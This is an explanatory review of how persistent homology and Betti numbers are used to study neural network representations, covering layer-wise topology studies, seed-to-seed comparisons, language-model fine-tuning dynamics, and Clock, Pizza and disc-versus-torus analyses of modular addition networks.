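Layers stretch some regions of the point cloud and shrink others, so a distance that is close in one layer may not be close in the next. The team therefore linked each point to its nearest neighbours and defined the distance between two points as the number of links on the shortest path between them. They chose the number of neighbours and the scale so that the input data had the correct Betti numbers, then used the same settings in every layer. For the discs, they used 14 neighbours and a scale of 2.5, which joins points at most two links apart because the distances are whole numbers.

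The number of pieces in the disc class fell through the layers, following similar curves in different training runs. How quickly it fell depended on the activation function, the fixed operation each unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, reduced the Betti numbers fastest. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them, was slower. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a smooth function that maps every value to between −1 and 1, was slowest, and in some runs the count rose from one layer to the next. The loops in the interlocked rings lasted longest, especially with tanh.

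Width had a less consistent effect. On the discs, narrow networks simplified the data faster than networks with 50 units per layer, and a three-unit layer in the middle forced a large drop in complexity. On the other two datasets, networks with 15 and 50 units per layer hardly differed. In shallower networks, most of the simplification happened in the last few layers.

For a given dataset and network design, the pattern of change in Betti numbers from layer to layer recurs across random seeds. Changing the design alters this pattern much more than the final Betti numbers, which are nearly determined by high accuracy. These networks give almost every member of a class an output close to 0 or close to 1, so each class has to end up as a tight cluster. Its final Betti numbers would be (1, 0, 0) in almost any successful classifier.

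The results for tanh also show that these measurements depend on more than topology. Applied to each coordinate, tanh is continuous and reversible, so in exact arithmetic it cannot change a Betti number. Naitzat and colleagues attribute the changes they measured to rounding. The method could also contribute. If a layer moves two discs very close together, points in one become neighbours of points in the other, and the method counts a single piece even though a narrow gap remains.

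### The choice of scale

With real data, nobody knows the correct Betti numbers in advance, so there is no obvious scale at which to compute them. *Neural Persistence* (2018) says persistent homology was developed because Betti numbers are too coarse and unstable for real-world data.

Naitzat and colleagues tested four real datasets, including the MNIST handwritten digits. They reduced each image to 50 numbers and trained networks with ten layers of ten units to separate one digit from the other nine. For the digit 0, they reported the sum of the first three Betti numbers at three scales.

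| Activation function | Scale | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 1.5 | 525 | 408 | 266 | 145 | 88 | 9 |
| Tanh | 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| Tanh | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 199 | 27 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the smallest scale, complexity falls steeply with both activation functions. At the middle scale, the tanh network's complexity drops to 1, rises to 14 and falls again. At the largest scale, there is almost no complexity to reduce. The same network could therefore appear to show a steady fall, a hump or no change, depending on which scale is measured.

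The team used a third of the 10,000 test images for these calculations, and about a tenth of those, roughly 330, would be zeros. With so few points, most of the 525 pieces, loops and voids probably reflect gaps in the sample rather than the shape of the digit.

The other three datasets contain measurements of radio signals from stars, of banknotes and of faulty motors. The results were broadly similar, and the ReLU networks again simplified the topology faster. For genuine banknotes, the ReLU network ended with one piece and the tanh network with two. The network design was the same in every case apart from the activation function, so these tests show that the pattern holds for new data but provide little evidence about other architectures.

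### A similar experiment with a different answer

Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik (2021), in *Activation Landscapes as a Topological Summary of Neural Network Performance*, rebuilt the dataset of discs in a plate and trained 100 ReLU networks on it from different random starting weights. They found that topological complexity did not fall steadily from layer to layer and that it tended to rise during training. They say this contradicts Naitzat and colleagues, and Ballester and colleagues describe it the same way.

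The two groups measured different quantities. Wheeler and colleagues used a persistence landscape, which turns each feature in a persistence diagram into a triangular tent. A feature with birth b and death d gives a tent with a base of d − b and half that height. The first function in the landscape follows the highest tent at each scale, the second follows the next highest, and so on. The complexity of a layer is the overall size (the norm) of these functions, which works out as

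√( Σ (dᵢ − bᵢ)³ / 12 ),

where the sum runs over all features.

Because the formula cubes each lifetime, a few long-lived loops outweigh many short-lived ones. Nine loops that each last 0.1 give a complexity of 0.027, while one loop that lasts 0.5 gives 0.102. A layer that replaced the nine loops with the one longer loop would cut β1 from nine to one but almost quadruple the complexity, so both groups could be right about the same network.

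Another difference is that Wheeler and colleagues followed the loops in the plate, while the clearest curves in the earlier study show the number of discs. They also used straight-line distances, after rescaling each layer so that its two farthest points were one unit apart. A class that only shrinks would then look unchanged.

In a second experiment, they trained ten networks on MNIST and analysed 2,000 images of all ten digits together, so the shape included the arrangement of the classes as well as the shape of each one. Towards the end of the network, the images of each digit seemed to cluster along a line leading out from the origin. The team used local homology, which here examines the region around the origin and treats everything beyond a set distance as one point. Ten lines that leave the origin and meet at that point form nine independent loops, so complexity near the output can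 rise because the network has separated the classes.

Wheeler and colleagues tested whether the changes during training were larger than chance would produce. They averaged the networks' landscapes at four levels of accuracy and used a permutation test to compare the averages. This test measures how often a difference at least as large arises when the group labels are shuffled at random. On the discs and plate, every pair of levels differed significantly, with p-values of 0.016 or less. This is good evidence that the average change recurs across seeds, although all 100 networks had the same design.

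### Larger image networks

In *Topology and geometry of data manifold in deep learning*, Magai and Ayzenberg (2022) compared four families of convolutional networks, all trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. For batches of 300 training images, each from a single class, they added up the lifetimes of the features in each persistence diagram. For connected pieces, this sum is the length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the points.

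The sums fell with depth, starting in the first blocks of ResNet but around the middle of MobileNetV2, a compact design for phones, and SE-ResNet, which adds a step that reweights the channels. ResNet's curves also differed between datasets. This variation within a shared general trend also appeared in the experiments on small networks.

However, these sums also fall when the activations become smaller. Magai and Ayzenberg gave every block the same width so that the number of dimensions would not affect the comparison, but this does not remove the effect of overall size. Their result may mainly show that trained networks pull members of a class closer together. Still, among 50 ResNets that all fitted the training data perfectly, smaller sums in the last layer were associated with higher accuracy on new images, with a correlation of about −0.9.

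Loop counts follow a less consistent pattern. Świder's master's thesis, *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures* (2024), counted the loops and voids in each of the 100 classes of another photograph collection, CIFAR-100. He first rescaled every activation vector to have the same mean and variance, which removes differences in overall size. In VGG19, the number of loops rose between the fourth and eighth convolutional layers, then stayed roughly level. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, it rose most in the last stage. In a Vision Transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words, it rose to about 500 per class in the middle of the network and fell to about 300 in the last block he examined.

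These counts include loops at every scale, most of which disappear soon after they form, so a rise may reflect finer irregularities in the point cloud rather than a more complex overall shape. The comparison between architectures is also uneven, because Świder trained the convolutional networks from scratch but started from a pretrained Vision Transformer. He lists the transformer's pretraining, higher accuracy and different design as possible reasons for its unusual pattern.

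Even closely related networks can differ. Świder measured the distances between the persistence diagrams of different classes and found that the average distance grew with depth in ResNet-18 but shrank in ResNet-50.

Suresh, Abrol and colleagues (2023) covered the most architectures in *On Characterizing the Evolution of Embedding Space of Neural Networks*, with nine networks pretrained on ImageNet. They treated the activations of each image as a three-dimensional block of numbers, rather than building a point cloud from many images. They counted the block's pieces, loops and voids at a fixed threshold, then averaged the totals over the images in a dataset. Naitzat and colleagues had called this kind of approach misguided, arguing that the object to study is the whole class of cat images, not a single cat image.

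Complexity fell overall in all the designs shown, though not at every step. It depended directly on the number of channels in a layer, and it dropped sharply at the pooling layers of DenseNet, which shrink the grid. The size of the block of numbers each layer produces probably also explains part of the overall fall, because a smaller block has less room for holes, whatever the network has learned. For a standard input, ResNet-18 produces about 200,000 numbers after its first stage (56 × 56 × 64) and about 25,000 after its last (7 × 7 × 512).

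Suresh and colleagues report that the curves keep nearly the same form, apart from a change of scale, across three image collections and different image and sample sizes. They did not retrain the networks on those collections, so this shows that the result is stable for new inputs to the same network, but not whether it would hold if the training data changed.

| Study | What the points or cells represent | Quantity | Change with depth |
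|---|---|---|---|
| Naitzat and colleagues | inputs from one class | Betti numbers at a fixed scale | falls, fastest with ReLU |
| Wheeler and colleagues, discs in a plate | inputs from one class | landscape norm for loops | no steady fall |
| Magai and Ayzenberg | images from one class | total lifetime of features | falls, starting at different depths |
| Świder | images from one class | all loops and voids that form | rises in ResNets; rises and then falls in the Vision Transformer |
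| Suresh and colleagues | activations of one image | Betti numbers at a fixed threshold | falls overall, with some rises |

The most consistent finding across these studies is that each class becomes more compact and less fragmented, while loops follow no common pattern. This fits the task, since a classifier has to bring the members of a class together but can succeed whether or not they lie on a ring. Athreya and Rosen (2025) give this reason for tracking only connected pieces in *HOLE*, a tool for visualising activations. They note that a loop describes the shape of one class's point cloud, not how well the network distinguishes that class from the others.

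### One hundred seeds of the same network

Purvine and colleagues tested most directly whether persistence diagrams recur across seeds. They trained 100 copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. For each convolutional layer, they passed 1,000 test images through the network, kept the activation vector with the largest norm from each image, and computed the persistence diagram of the resulting point cloud.

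They compared diagrams with the sliced Wasserstein distance. It projects both diagrams onto lines at many angles, pairs their features along each line, which is easy in one dimension, and averages the resulting distances.

Within a single network, the distances between layers formed a grid-like pattern. Other researchers had seen a similar pattern with a different measure and attributed it to ResNet's shortcut connections. Purvine and colleagues then measured the distances from the ninth layer of one network, A, to every layer of A and to every layer of a second network, B. The two sets of distances had an average correlation of 0.907 over the 99 possible choices of B. Averaged over all the layers of A, the correlation was 0.910. The two sets also looked almost identical when plotted, and the researchers concluded that the seed has almost no effect on this measure.

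A measure might give similar results across seeds simply because it responds to very little, so the team also tested its sensitivity. They removed principal components from a layer's point cloud and measured the distance between the original diagram and the new one. They compared this with the average distance between diagrams of the same layer in different seeds. If removing important components changes the diagram less than changing the seed does, the measure can't distinguish a serious loss of information from ordinary variation.

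The sensitivity depended heavily on layer depth, and Purvine and colleagues say that the measure lacks some of the qualities of a good similarity measure. This weakens the result for seeds, because where a diagram barely reacts to lost information, its agreement across seeds is only weak evidence of what the networks have in common.

Similar distances also do not prove that the same loops are present, because the correlation used to compare them ignores constant differences. If the distances from layer 9 to three layers of A were 1, 2 and 3, and the distances to the matching layers of B were 11, 12 and 13, the correlation would still be 1. The correlation alone would not rule out such a large offset, though the similar plots make it unlikely here.

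A distance also combines many features into one number. If the diagram for a cloud of 1,000 points includes connected pieces, their 999 mergers could easily outweigh a handful of loops. Two layers could then be close even if only one had a long-lived loop.

Finally, a persistence diagram does not record where each image lies in the point cloud, just as it cannot show the order of the weekdays on a circle. *Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations* (2024) cites a proof by Chazal and co-workers that differences in geometry set an upper limit on differences in topology. Two similar clouds must therefore have similar diagrams, but dissimilar clouds can have them too.

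### Comparing two networks input by input

Measures that keep track of the inputs avoid this last problem. The researcher runs the same images through both networks and puts the activation vectors in two tables, X and Y, with the same image in the same row of each. One standard measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, rotates or reflects one cloud to match the other as closely as possible and adds up what remains:

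min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖²,

where Q can be any rotation or reflection. (Some versions take the square root.)

Suppose two networks each place the same four images at the corners of a square, with every corner one unit from the centre. Going around the square, the images are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 in network A and 1, 3, 2, 4 in network B. Both squares have the same persistence diagram, so any distance between the diagrams is zero. The Procrustes measure gives 4, because no rotation or reflection can line up all four images. It would give zero if the order were the same.

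Procrustes has the opposite weakness, because it penalises any stretching. It would count a circle and a long, thin ellipse as different even if they contained the same images in the same order, although their topology is identical. An ideal measure would tolerate stretching but still require the same images to form the same loop. Purvine and colleagues mention a topological alternative, Representation Topology Divergence, which Barannikov and co-workers published in 2022. Like Procrustes, it works from tables with matching rows. Purvine and colleagues left a thorough comparison with their own measure for later work.

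Even when two convolutional networks are given the same image, the longest vector might come from a horse's head in one network and its legs in the other. Methods that use the whole grid of vectors avoid this problem.

A researcher who finds a long-lived loop in one network can also list the images along it and check whether they form a loop, in the same order, in the other network. Many different paths can go around the same hole, so it would be sensible to try several. A match would support the stronger claim that the loop recurs with the same meaning.

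### Language models during fine-tuning

*Hidden Holes* (2024) uses Betti numbers to track how language models' representations change as the models learn from text, with each token in a sentence as a point. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one point per prompt, taken from the prompt's last token. A loop would therefore describe relations between words in a sentence in the first study, but between whole prompts in the second.

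Malhotra and colleagues studied TinyLlama, Gemma 3, Phi-3-mini and Mistral, which have 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on examples of helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture, keeping the original weights unchanged and training only a small set of added ones. At regular points in training, they ran the same 750 prompts through the model and computed persistence diagrams for five layers.

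The Wasserstein distance between the loops at one checkpoint and those at the next measured how fast the topology was changing. In all four models, this speed rose early in fine-tuning, peaked and then fell. The peak came earlier in the two larger models. In Gemma, the peak came near step 20 for all three seeds and all three kinds of training data. The pattern also recurred across seeds in TinyLlama and Mistral.

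As a check, the team shuffled the order of the checkpoints and recalculated the share of change that fell in the first third of training. The real share was higher than the shuffled average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training data, so the concentration of change early in training is unlikely to result from how they divided up the training.

This is a recurring pattern in time rather than a recurring shape, since two models could reorganise at the same step and end up with different loops. An early peak is also fairly unsurprising, because fine-tuning often changes a model fastest at the start. Three simpler measures (the movement of the point cloud's centre, its total variance and the average distance between points) showed the same early burst. Persistent homology still added some information, because the loops kept changing after the simpler measures had settled.

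The models differed on one measure, the entropy of the lifetimes of connected pieces, which is high when the lifetimes are similar and low when a few dominate. Fine-tuning lowered this entropy in TinyLlama, Gemma and Mistral but raised it in Phi-3. Phi-3 was the only model that had already been trained to follow instructions, and Malhotra and colleagues conclude that a model's starting state matters more than its size.

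That explanation is plausible, but it rests on one model. Phi-3 also differs from the others in design and original training data, and it was not among the three models that the team fine-tuned with several seeds. Comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model would be a stronger test. The entropy measure also calls for caution, because when the team compared their activations with random point clouds of the same size and dimension, they found the informative signal in how all 41 topological measurements changed together, not in single numbers such as entropy.

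The study therefore supports a limited form of generalisation, since the timing of the change recurs across four model families but its direction varies. Malhotra and colleagues did not test whether the same prompts form the same loops in different models.

### Sample size and outliers

Many of these comparisons depend on the number of inputs. Świder computed persistence diagrams for VGG19 and ResNet-18 using 50 to 500 images per class. In the late layers, the number of loops and voids increased sharply as he added images. Training and test data gave almost identical results when the number of images was equal, but 100 and 500 training images gave noticeably different results. Comparing 500 training images with 100 test images could therefore make an effect of sample size look like a difference between training and test data.

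In a late layer of VGG19, the bottleneck distance between a subsample's diagram and the full one stopped falling at about 250 images, which suggests a rough minimum sample size for this kind of data. Even with a larger sample, a single outlier can change a diagram considerably. For example, the loop formed by twelve evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 lasts from 0.518 to 1.732. A point added at the centre joins all the others at a distance of 1 and fills the loop at that scale, which cuts the loop's lifetime by 60 per cent, from 1.214 to 0.482.

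Outliers may also be more common in some architectures than in others. Świder applied a standard method for removing them and found very few in the convolutional networks. In the Vision Transformer, the method typically removed about ten of the 500 images per class in the first and last blocks, and more than 50 for some classes in the last. The result of comparing a ResNet with a transformer could therefore depend on whether the researcher removes outliers.

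Repeating the analysis on several subsamples shows how much the results vary. Purvine and colleagues averaged distances between layers over ten batches of 1,000 images, and Athreya and Rosen repeated their analysis on ten sets of inputs. Malhotra and colleagues drew 64 subsamples from each point cloud. The subsamples overlap, so they are not independent, and the team averaged over them before running any statistical tests.

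For claims about training, each training run is one independent observation. If a study has one run for each of three kinds of training data, a permutation test of how far apart the three runs are is useless, because swapping the labels doesn't change the result. With three runs of each kind, there are 280 ways to divide the nine runs into three equal groups, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004. This is why Malhotra and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds where they could.

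### Noise and chance

Damrich and colleagues used a noisy circle to show that straight-line distances can hide a real loop when noise is spread over many dimensions. Naitzat and colleagues measured distance by counting links between neighbouring points. This gives some protection because the paths follow the cloud of points instead of cutting across it, but noise can still create shortcuts. In a ring of 100 points, each linked only to the points beside it, opposite points are 50 links apart. If noise links two opposite points, the distance between them falls to one and the large loop splits into two smaller ones. Damrich and colleagues recommend random-walk distances, which are less sensitive to one stray link because they depend on many paths.

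The opposite error is to treat an accidental loop as real. Random points form loops too, so a researcher needs to know how long loops can persist by chance. A simple approach is to generate 99 random clouds with the same number of points and the same variance in each direction as the activations, and record the longest-lived loop in each. If the longest-lived loop in the activations outlasts all 99, the p-value is 0.01.

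Malhotra and colleagues used random clouds that spread equally in all directions. Activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and this alone could make the activations' persistence diagrams differ from those of the random clouds. Random clouds with the same unequal spread are a stricter baseline, so a loop that stands out against them is stronger evidence of topological structure.

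An untrained network provides another baseline, because any loop present with random weights comes from the images and the architecture, not from learning. Świder compared three versions of ResNet-50: one with random weights, one pretrained, and one fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Their persistence diagrams from a middle layer differed in the number and position of their features. The pretrained and fine-tuned networks were fairly similar in the early layers and diverged from the middle onwards.

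Testing many layers makes false positives more likely. If a researcher tests 16 layers separately and accepts any loop with a p-value below 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is about 56 per cent, assuming the tests are independent. A stricter threshold reduces this risk, as does choosing the layer in one network and then testing for the loop in a second network with a different seed. The second test also shows whether the loop recurs.

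## Controlled experiments on tasks whose structure is known

A researcher who finds a loop in the activations of an image network usually has no independent way to know whether it should be there. Small mathematical tasks avoid this problem because their structure is known. Researchers can also run every possible input and train hundreds of networks with little compute, changing one thing at a time.

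### Modular addition

The most studied of these tasks is modular addition. The inputs are two whole numbers, a and b, each between 0 and n − 1, and the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by n. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Adding days to a weekday or months to a month is the same operation with n equal to 7 or 12, and researchers have studied both in Llama language models. Many experiments use n = 59, which gives 59² = 3,481 possible input pairs.

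The network represents each number with a vector called an embedding. The embeddings start out random, so they don't encode that 4 comes between 3 and 5. After training, the embeddings often contain circles. A circle of frequency k places the number a at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/n.

The frequency determines which numbers are neighbours. With n = 59 and k = 17, the order around the circle is 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is one more than twice 59. With k = 3, the order is 0, 20, 40, 1 and so on. There are 29 such orders, counting mirror images as the same. A persistence diagram cannot distinguish them, just as it cannot distinguish the possible orders of the weekdays.

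### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described two ways for a network to calculate with such a circle. Nanda and co-workers had already found the first, the Clock algorithm, in a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It adds the two angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, or 30° after a full turn, which is the position of 1. Each possible answer c then gets a score, called a logit, of

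cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is correct. To add angles, the network has to multiply the coordinates of one point by those of the other. A transformer can do this with attention, the mechanism that controls how much each position in the input draws on the others.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives a point inside the circle. The average of 10 and 3 lies at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. Doubling the angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. The average of 6 and 7 lies on the opposite side, at 195°, but doubling that gives 390°, which is also the position of 1. All pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to work out which line is nearest. The regions nearest each line look like two facing slices of pizza. The logit is

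|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the distance of the average from the centre, which is 0.97 for 6 and 7 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. It is zero for numbers that lie opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, so the average on one circle cannot distinguish these two pairs, although their answers are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

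Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers with n = 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which treats all positions alike and so cannot multiply. Both had circular embeddings and answered correctly, but they differed in other respects. In the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the logits from each of its three main circles, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

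The networks also differed on two other measures. "Distance irrelevance" is low when the correct answer's logit depends strongly on a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. "Gradient symmetricity" measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. It was 99 per cent with constant attention and 33 per cent with ordinary attention.

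The team then blended the two kinds of attention in different proportions. Pizza dominated when attention was mostly constant and Clock when it was mostly learned, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the switch to Clock needed a larger share of learned attention. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), a study of how networks learn modular addition, also reports the Pizza algorithm.

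These results looked like a counterexample to universality. The networks were trained on the same task and data, reached the same accuracy and had the same circle in their embeddings, yet they appeared to use the circle for different calculations.

The constant-attention network also contained circles that it barely used. Each of its three main circles had a companion that placed numbers from opposite sides of the main circle close together, which may have compensated for the main circle's weakness. Zhong and colleagues found that the three companions alone gave only 16.7 per cent accuracy. They suggest that the companions helped early in training and then lost their importance. An analyst looking only at the embeddings would have counted six circles and had no reason to think that three of them mattered much less.

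Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings. The figure was 10 per cent with two layers, 12 per cent with three and 6 per cent with four. In some of the transformers without circular embeddings, the embeddings formed a line or a looping three-dimensional curve.

These percentages probably understate how often circles occur, because the test required each of the first four principal components to be an almost pure wave of a single frequency. A network with two circles of similar size can fail, because its principal components may mix the two frequencies. But the team left the non-circular networks largely unexplained, so the later debate about Clock and Pizza mostly concerns the networks that are easiest to interpret.

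### Matched phases give a disc, and independent phases a torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza networks are not fundamentally different. They start from a finding about individual units by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. In the first layer after the embeddings or attention, the weighted sum that a unit computes is usually close to

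cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + ψ),

where θa = 2πfa/n and θb = 2πfb/n. Such a unit, which they call a simple neuron, has one frequency f and two phases, φ and ψ, which determine the values of a and b that it responds to most strongly. The analysis groups all the units with the same frequency and treats their outputs as one point cloud, with one point for each of the 3,481 pairs of inputs.

The shape of this cloud depends on the phases. If φ = ψ in every unit, the formula for the cosine of a sum turns each unit's output into

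(cos θa + cos θb) cos φ − (sin θa + sin θb) sin φ.

Only the two quantities in brackets depend on the inputs, so the cloud lies in a plane however many units there are. Its points are sums of two points on a circle, and these sums fill a disc. If the two phases vary independently, the outputs depend on four separate quantities: cos θa, sin θa, cos θb and sin θb. The first pair gives a position on one circle and the second pair a position on another, so the cloud is a torus. This is the paper's central theorem. Neither case produces a Clock, whose points would lie on a single circle at the angle of a + b.

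The team tested four designs. MLP-Add adds the two embeddings and passes the result to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers. MLP-Concat joins the embeddings end to end instead of adding them. The other two are Zhong and colleagues' transformers with constant and learned attention.

| Design | First-layer shape | Variance explained by principal components |
|---|---|---|
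| MLP-Add | disc | first two: over 99% |
| Constant attention ("Pizza") | disc | first two: over 99% |
| Learned attention ("Clock") | disc | first two: over 99% |
| MLP-Concat | torus | first four: about 25% each |

The transformers in this comparison were trained networks that Zhong's group had published. One that the group had classified as a Clock turned out to contain a disc. Its units also responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues had associated with Pizza.

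The units in MLP-Add receive only the sum of the embeddings, so they must treat a and b identically, and the phases for a and b must match. The disc therefore follows from the architecture and is not a discovery about learning. The transformers are more informative because their phases can differ.

To see how often phases match, the team recorded the pair (a, b) to which each unit responded most strongly. If the phases match, this pair lies on the diagonal a = b. According to the appendices, they trained 703 one-layer networks of each design, or 2,812 in total, although the main text could be read as giving 703 across all four designs. In both transformers, most pairs lay on or near the diagonal, with slightly more spread under learned attention. In MLP-Concat, the pairs were widely scattered.

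### Do the two transformers really match?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare the designs using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions. It is zero when the distributions are identical and, in the form they use, cannot exceed about 1.41. The third column below uses each unit's average response position instead of its peak. The last two columns apply the same distance to Zhong and colleagues' measures. Each column concerns a different quantity, so values are best compared within a column.

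| Designs compared | Peak position | Distance from the diagonal | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.773 | 0.211 |
| MLP-Add and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.773 | 1.276 | 0.774 |
| MLP-Add and learned attention | 0.124 | 0.752 | 0.984 | 0.727 |
| Constant attention and MLP-Concat | 0.199 | 0.702 | 1.380 | 1.244 |
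| Learned attention and MLP-Concat | 0.172 | 0.639 | 1.256 | 1.109 |
| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.289 | 0.915 | 1.383 | 1.250 |

The two transformers are very similar in peak position. (A figure caption gives 0.024 instead of 0.034, which makes no practical difference.) The small difference between the models is statistically significant, but the test treats units as independent even though many come from the same training run, so the p-values are less informative than the distances.

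Among the other columns, gradient symmetricity still separates the two transformers clearly, with a distance of 0.773. The researchers note that neither of the older measures always identifies the design, and the distributions overlap. But a difference of this size suggests that the two kinds of network often respond differently to their inputs, even when their first layers have similar shapes.

The paper is also inconsistent about MLP-Add. The main text describes it as nearly the same as the two transformers, but an appendix concludes that the transformers are "far from vector addition". The third column supports the appendix, with both transformers slightly further from MLP-Add than from MLP-Concat.

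The team also used only one learning rate and one strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for each design, which limits the findings. Zhong and colleagues had found that the choice between Clock and Pizza depends on width as well as attention, so 703 seeds at one setting do not cover the range in which the original disagreement arose. McCracken and colleagues partly filled this gap by testing many learning rates and weight decays, and they still found that simple neurons gave the best fit in the first layer.

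### A common family with different Betti numbers

A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0) and a torus has (1, 2, 1), so by the usual topological test MLP-Concat has a different structure from the other three designs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still place all four in one family because the disc is a linear projection of the torus, obtained by adding the torus's two circles together coordinate by coordinate.

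This criterion is weak on its own because projections can destroy topology. Other linear projections of the same torus give a circle, a line segment or a single point. The projection onto the disc also loses information that the task needs. Every pair (a, b) has its own point on the torus, but (a, b) and (b, a) coincide on the disc. This is harmless because their sums are equal, but the Pizza algorithm has a weak spot at the centre of the disc, where all pairs of opposite numbers land even though their sums differ.

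A better argument for a common family is that the theorem's formulas connect the disc and the torus continuously. If a unit's two phases differ by Δ, the share of its variance outside the plane of the disc is sin²(Δ/2). If Δ varies at random over the whole circle, this share averages one half, and each of the four dimensions has 25 per cent of the variance, as in MLP-Concat. If the disc's two dimensions explain over 99 per cent of the variance, the phases typically differ by less than about 11.5°, or two steps on a circle of 59 numbers.

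Unless the phases match exactly, such a cloud is usually a very flat torus. Persistent homology may identify it as a disc because noise hides the thin directions or the scale is too coarse. A gradual change in the phases can therefore appear as an abrupt change in the Betti numbers, between (1, 0, 0) for a disc and (1, 2, 1) for a torus.

The team computed Betti numbers for each frequency group in networks with one, two and three layers, using 100 seeds per model. In the first layer, MLP-Add and both transformers mostly gave discs, while MLP-Concat gave a torus. From the second layer onwards, MLP-Add and the transformers gave a mixture of discs and circles, while MLP-Concat gave a circle. The two transformers gave nearly identical results at every depth, except that the one with learned attention had fewer discs in the later layers.

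Some of the discs are errors. The logits should form a ring, since the answers lie on a circle. The researchers checked some of the logit discs by hand and found that in every case persistent homology had missed a small hole.

The Pizza formula shows why a central hole is easy to miss. With n = 59, the logits for one frequency form 30 concentric rings of 59 points each. If the outermost ring has radius 1, the innermost has radius 0.027 and the next has radius 0.080. In a Vietoris-Rips complex, the central hole fills at a distance of about 0.047, before the two innermost rings connect at 0.053, so the cloud looks like a disc by the time it is in one piece. The published counts therefore depend on the size of the hole as well as on whether there is one. Comparing the two transformers is still reasonable, because the same method was applied to both, but the proportions of discs and circles are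 less reliable.

The study weakens the claim that the two transformers have completely different first-layer representations. It provides less support for the claim that they run the same algorithm, because much of its evidence concerns the first layer, whereas Zhong and colleagues based their argument on how the logits respond to the inputs.

### How many circles, and which ones

McCracken and colleagues suggest that all these networks approximate a method based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If n is a product of numbers with no common factors, the theorem lets one solve a problem for each factor and combine the results. For example, let n = 91 = 7 × 13, and suppose the answer leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 satisfies both among the numbers from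 0 to 90.

Since 59 is prime, the exact method does not work. A unit of frequency 17 can still respond to a run of numbers that are neighbours on its circle, such as 0, 7 and 14. McCracken and colleagues call such a run an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and together they determine it. The researchers tested MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In many settings, they could replace the units with fitted waves without reducing accuracy, which is stronger evidence than a good fit alone.

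The account is broad, which makes agreement easier to find. A cosine is positive along one arc of its circle, so any unit that follows a single cosine responds to an approximate coset. Much of the common algorithm therefore follows from knowing that the units' responses are waves.

The number of circles varies with the network's design. MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn all 29 frequencies for n = 59. Adding trainable embeddings or more layers reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues prove that a handful can be enough. For n = 59, four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of scoring the correct answer above every other by a tenth of its maximum score. They do not know why adding embeddings or layers reduces the number of frequencies.

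Networks trained from different seeds also learn different frequencies. There are 23,751 possible sets of four frequencies out of 29, so two networks that learn theirs independently will rarely have the same set. Their representations contain the same kinds of shapes, but with the numbers in different orders. A researcher can correct for this by relabelling the numbers, because multiplying every number by a fixed amount turns one circular order into another. Real concepts such as weekdays have no equally simple relabelling.

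Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found similar variation on a wider set of tasks involving groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined, such as rotations or rearrangements of objects. Modular addition is the simplest case. They trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups with four seeds each and concluded that all the networks used the same general method, which represents each operation as a matrix, multiplies the matrices and converts the product back into an answer. A group has several basic families of matrices, called irreducible representations. In modular addition, these are rotations, and each frequency gives its own family.

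One network examined in detail had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, and it used two families. Removing the product for the more important family raised the network's loss, a measure of its error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, so the network depended on that product.

Across 50 seeds on the same task, the networks most often used these two families, but some used others, and the number of families varied. No network used the one six-dimensional family. Transformers learned fewer families than MLPs, although they had more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that weak universality held but strong universality did not, because the general method recurred while the particular features learned were somewhat arbitrary.

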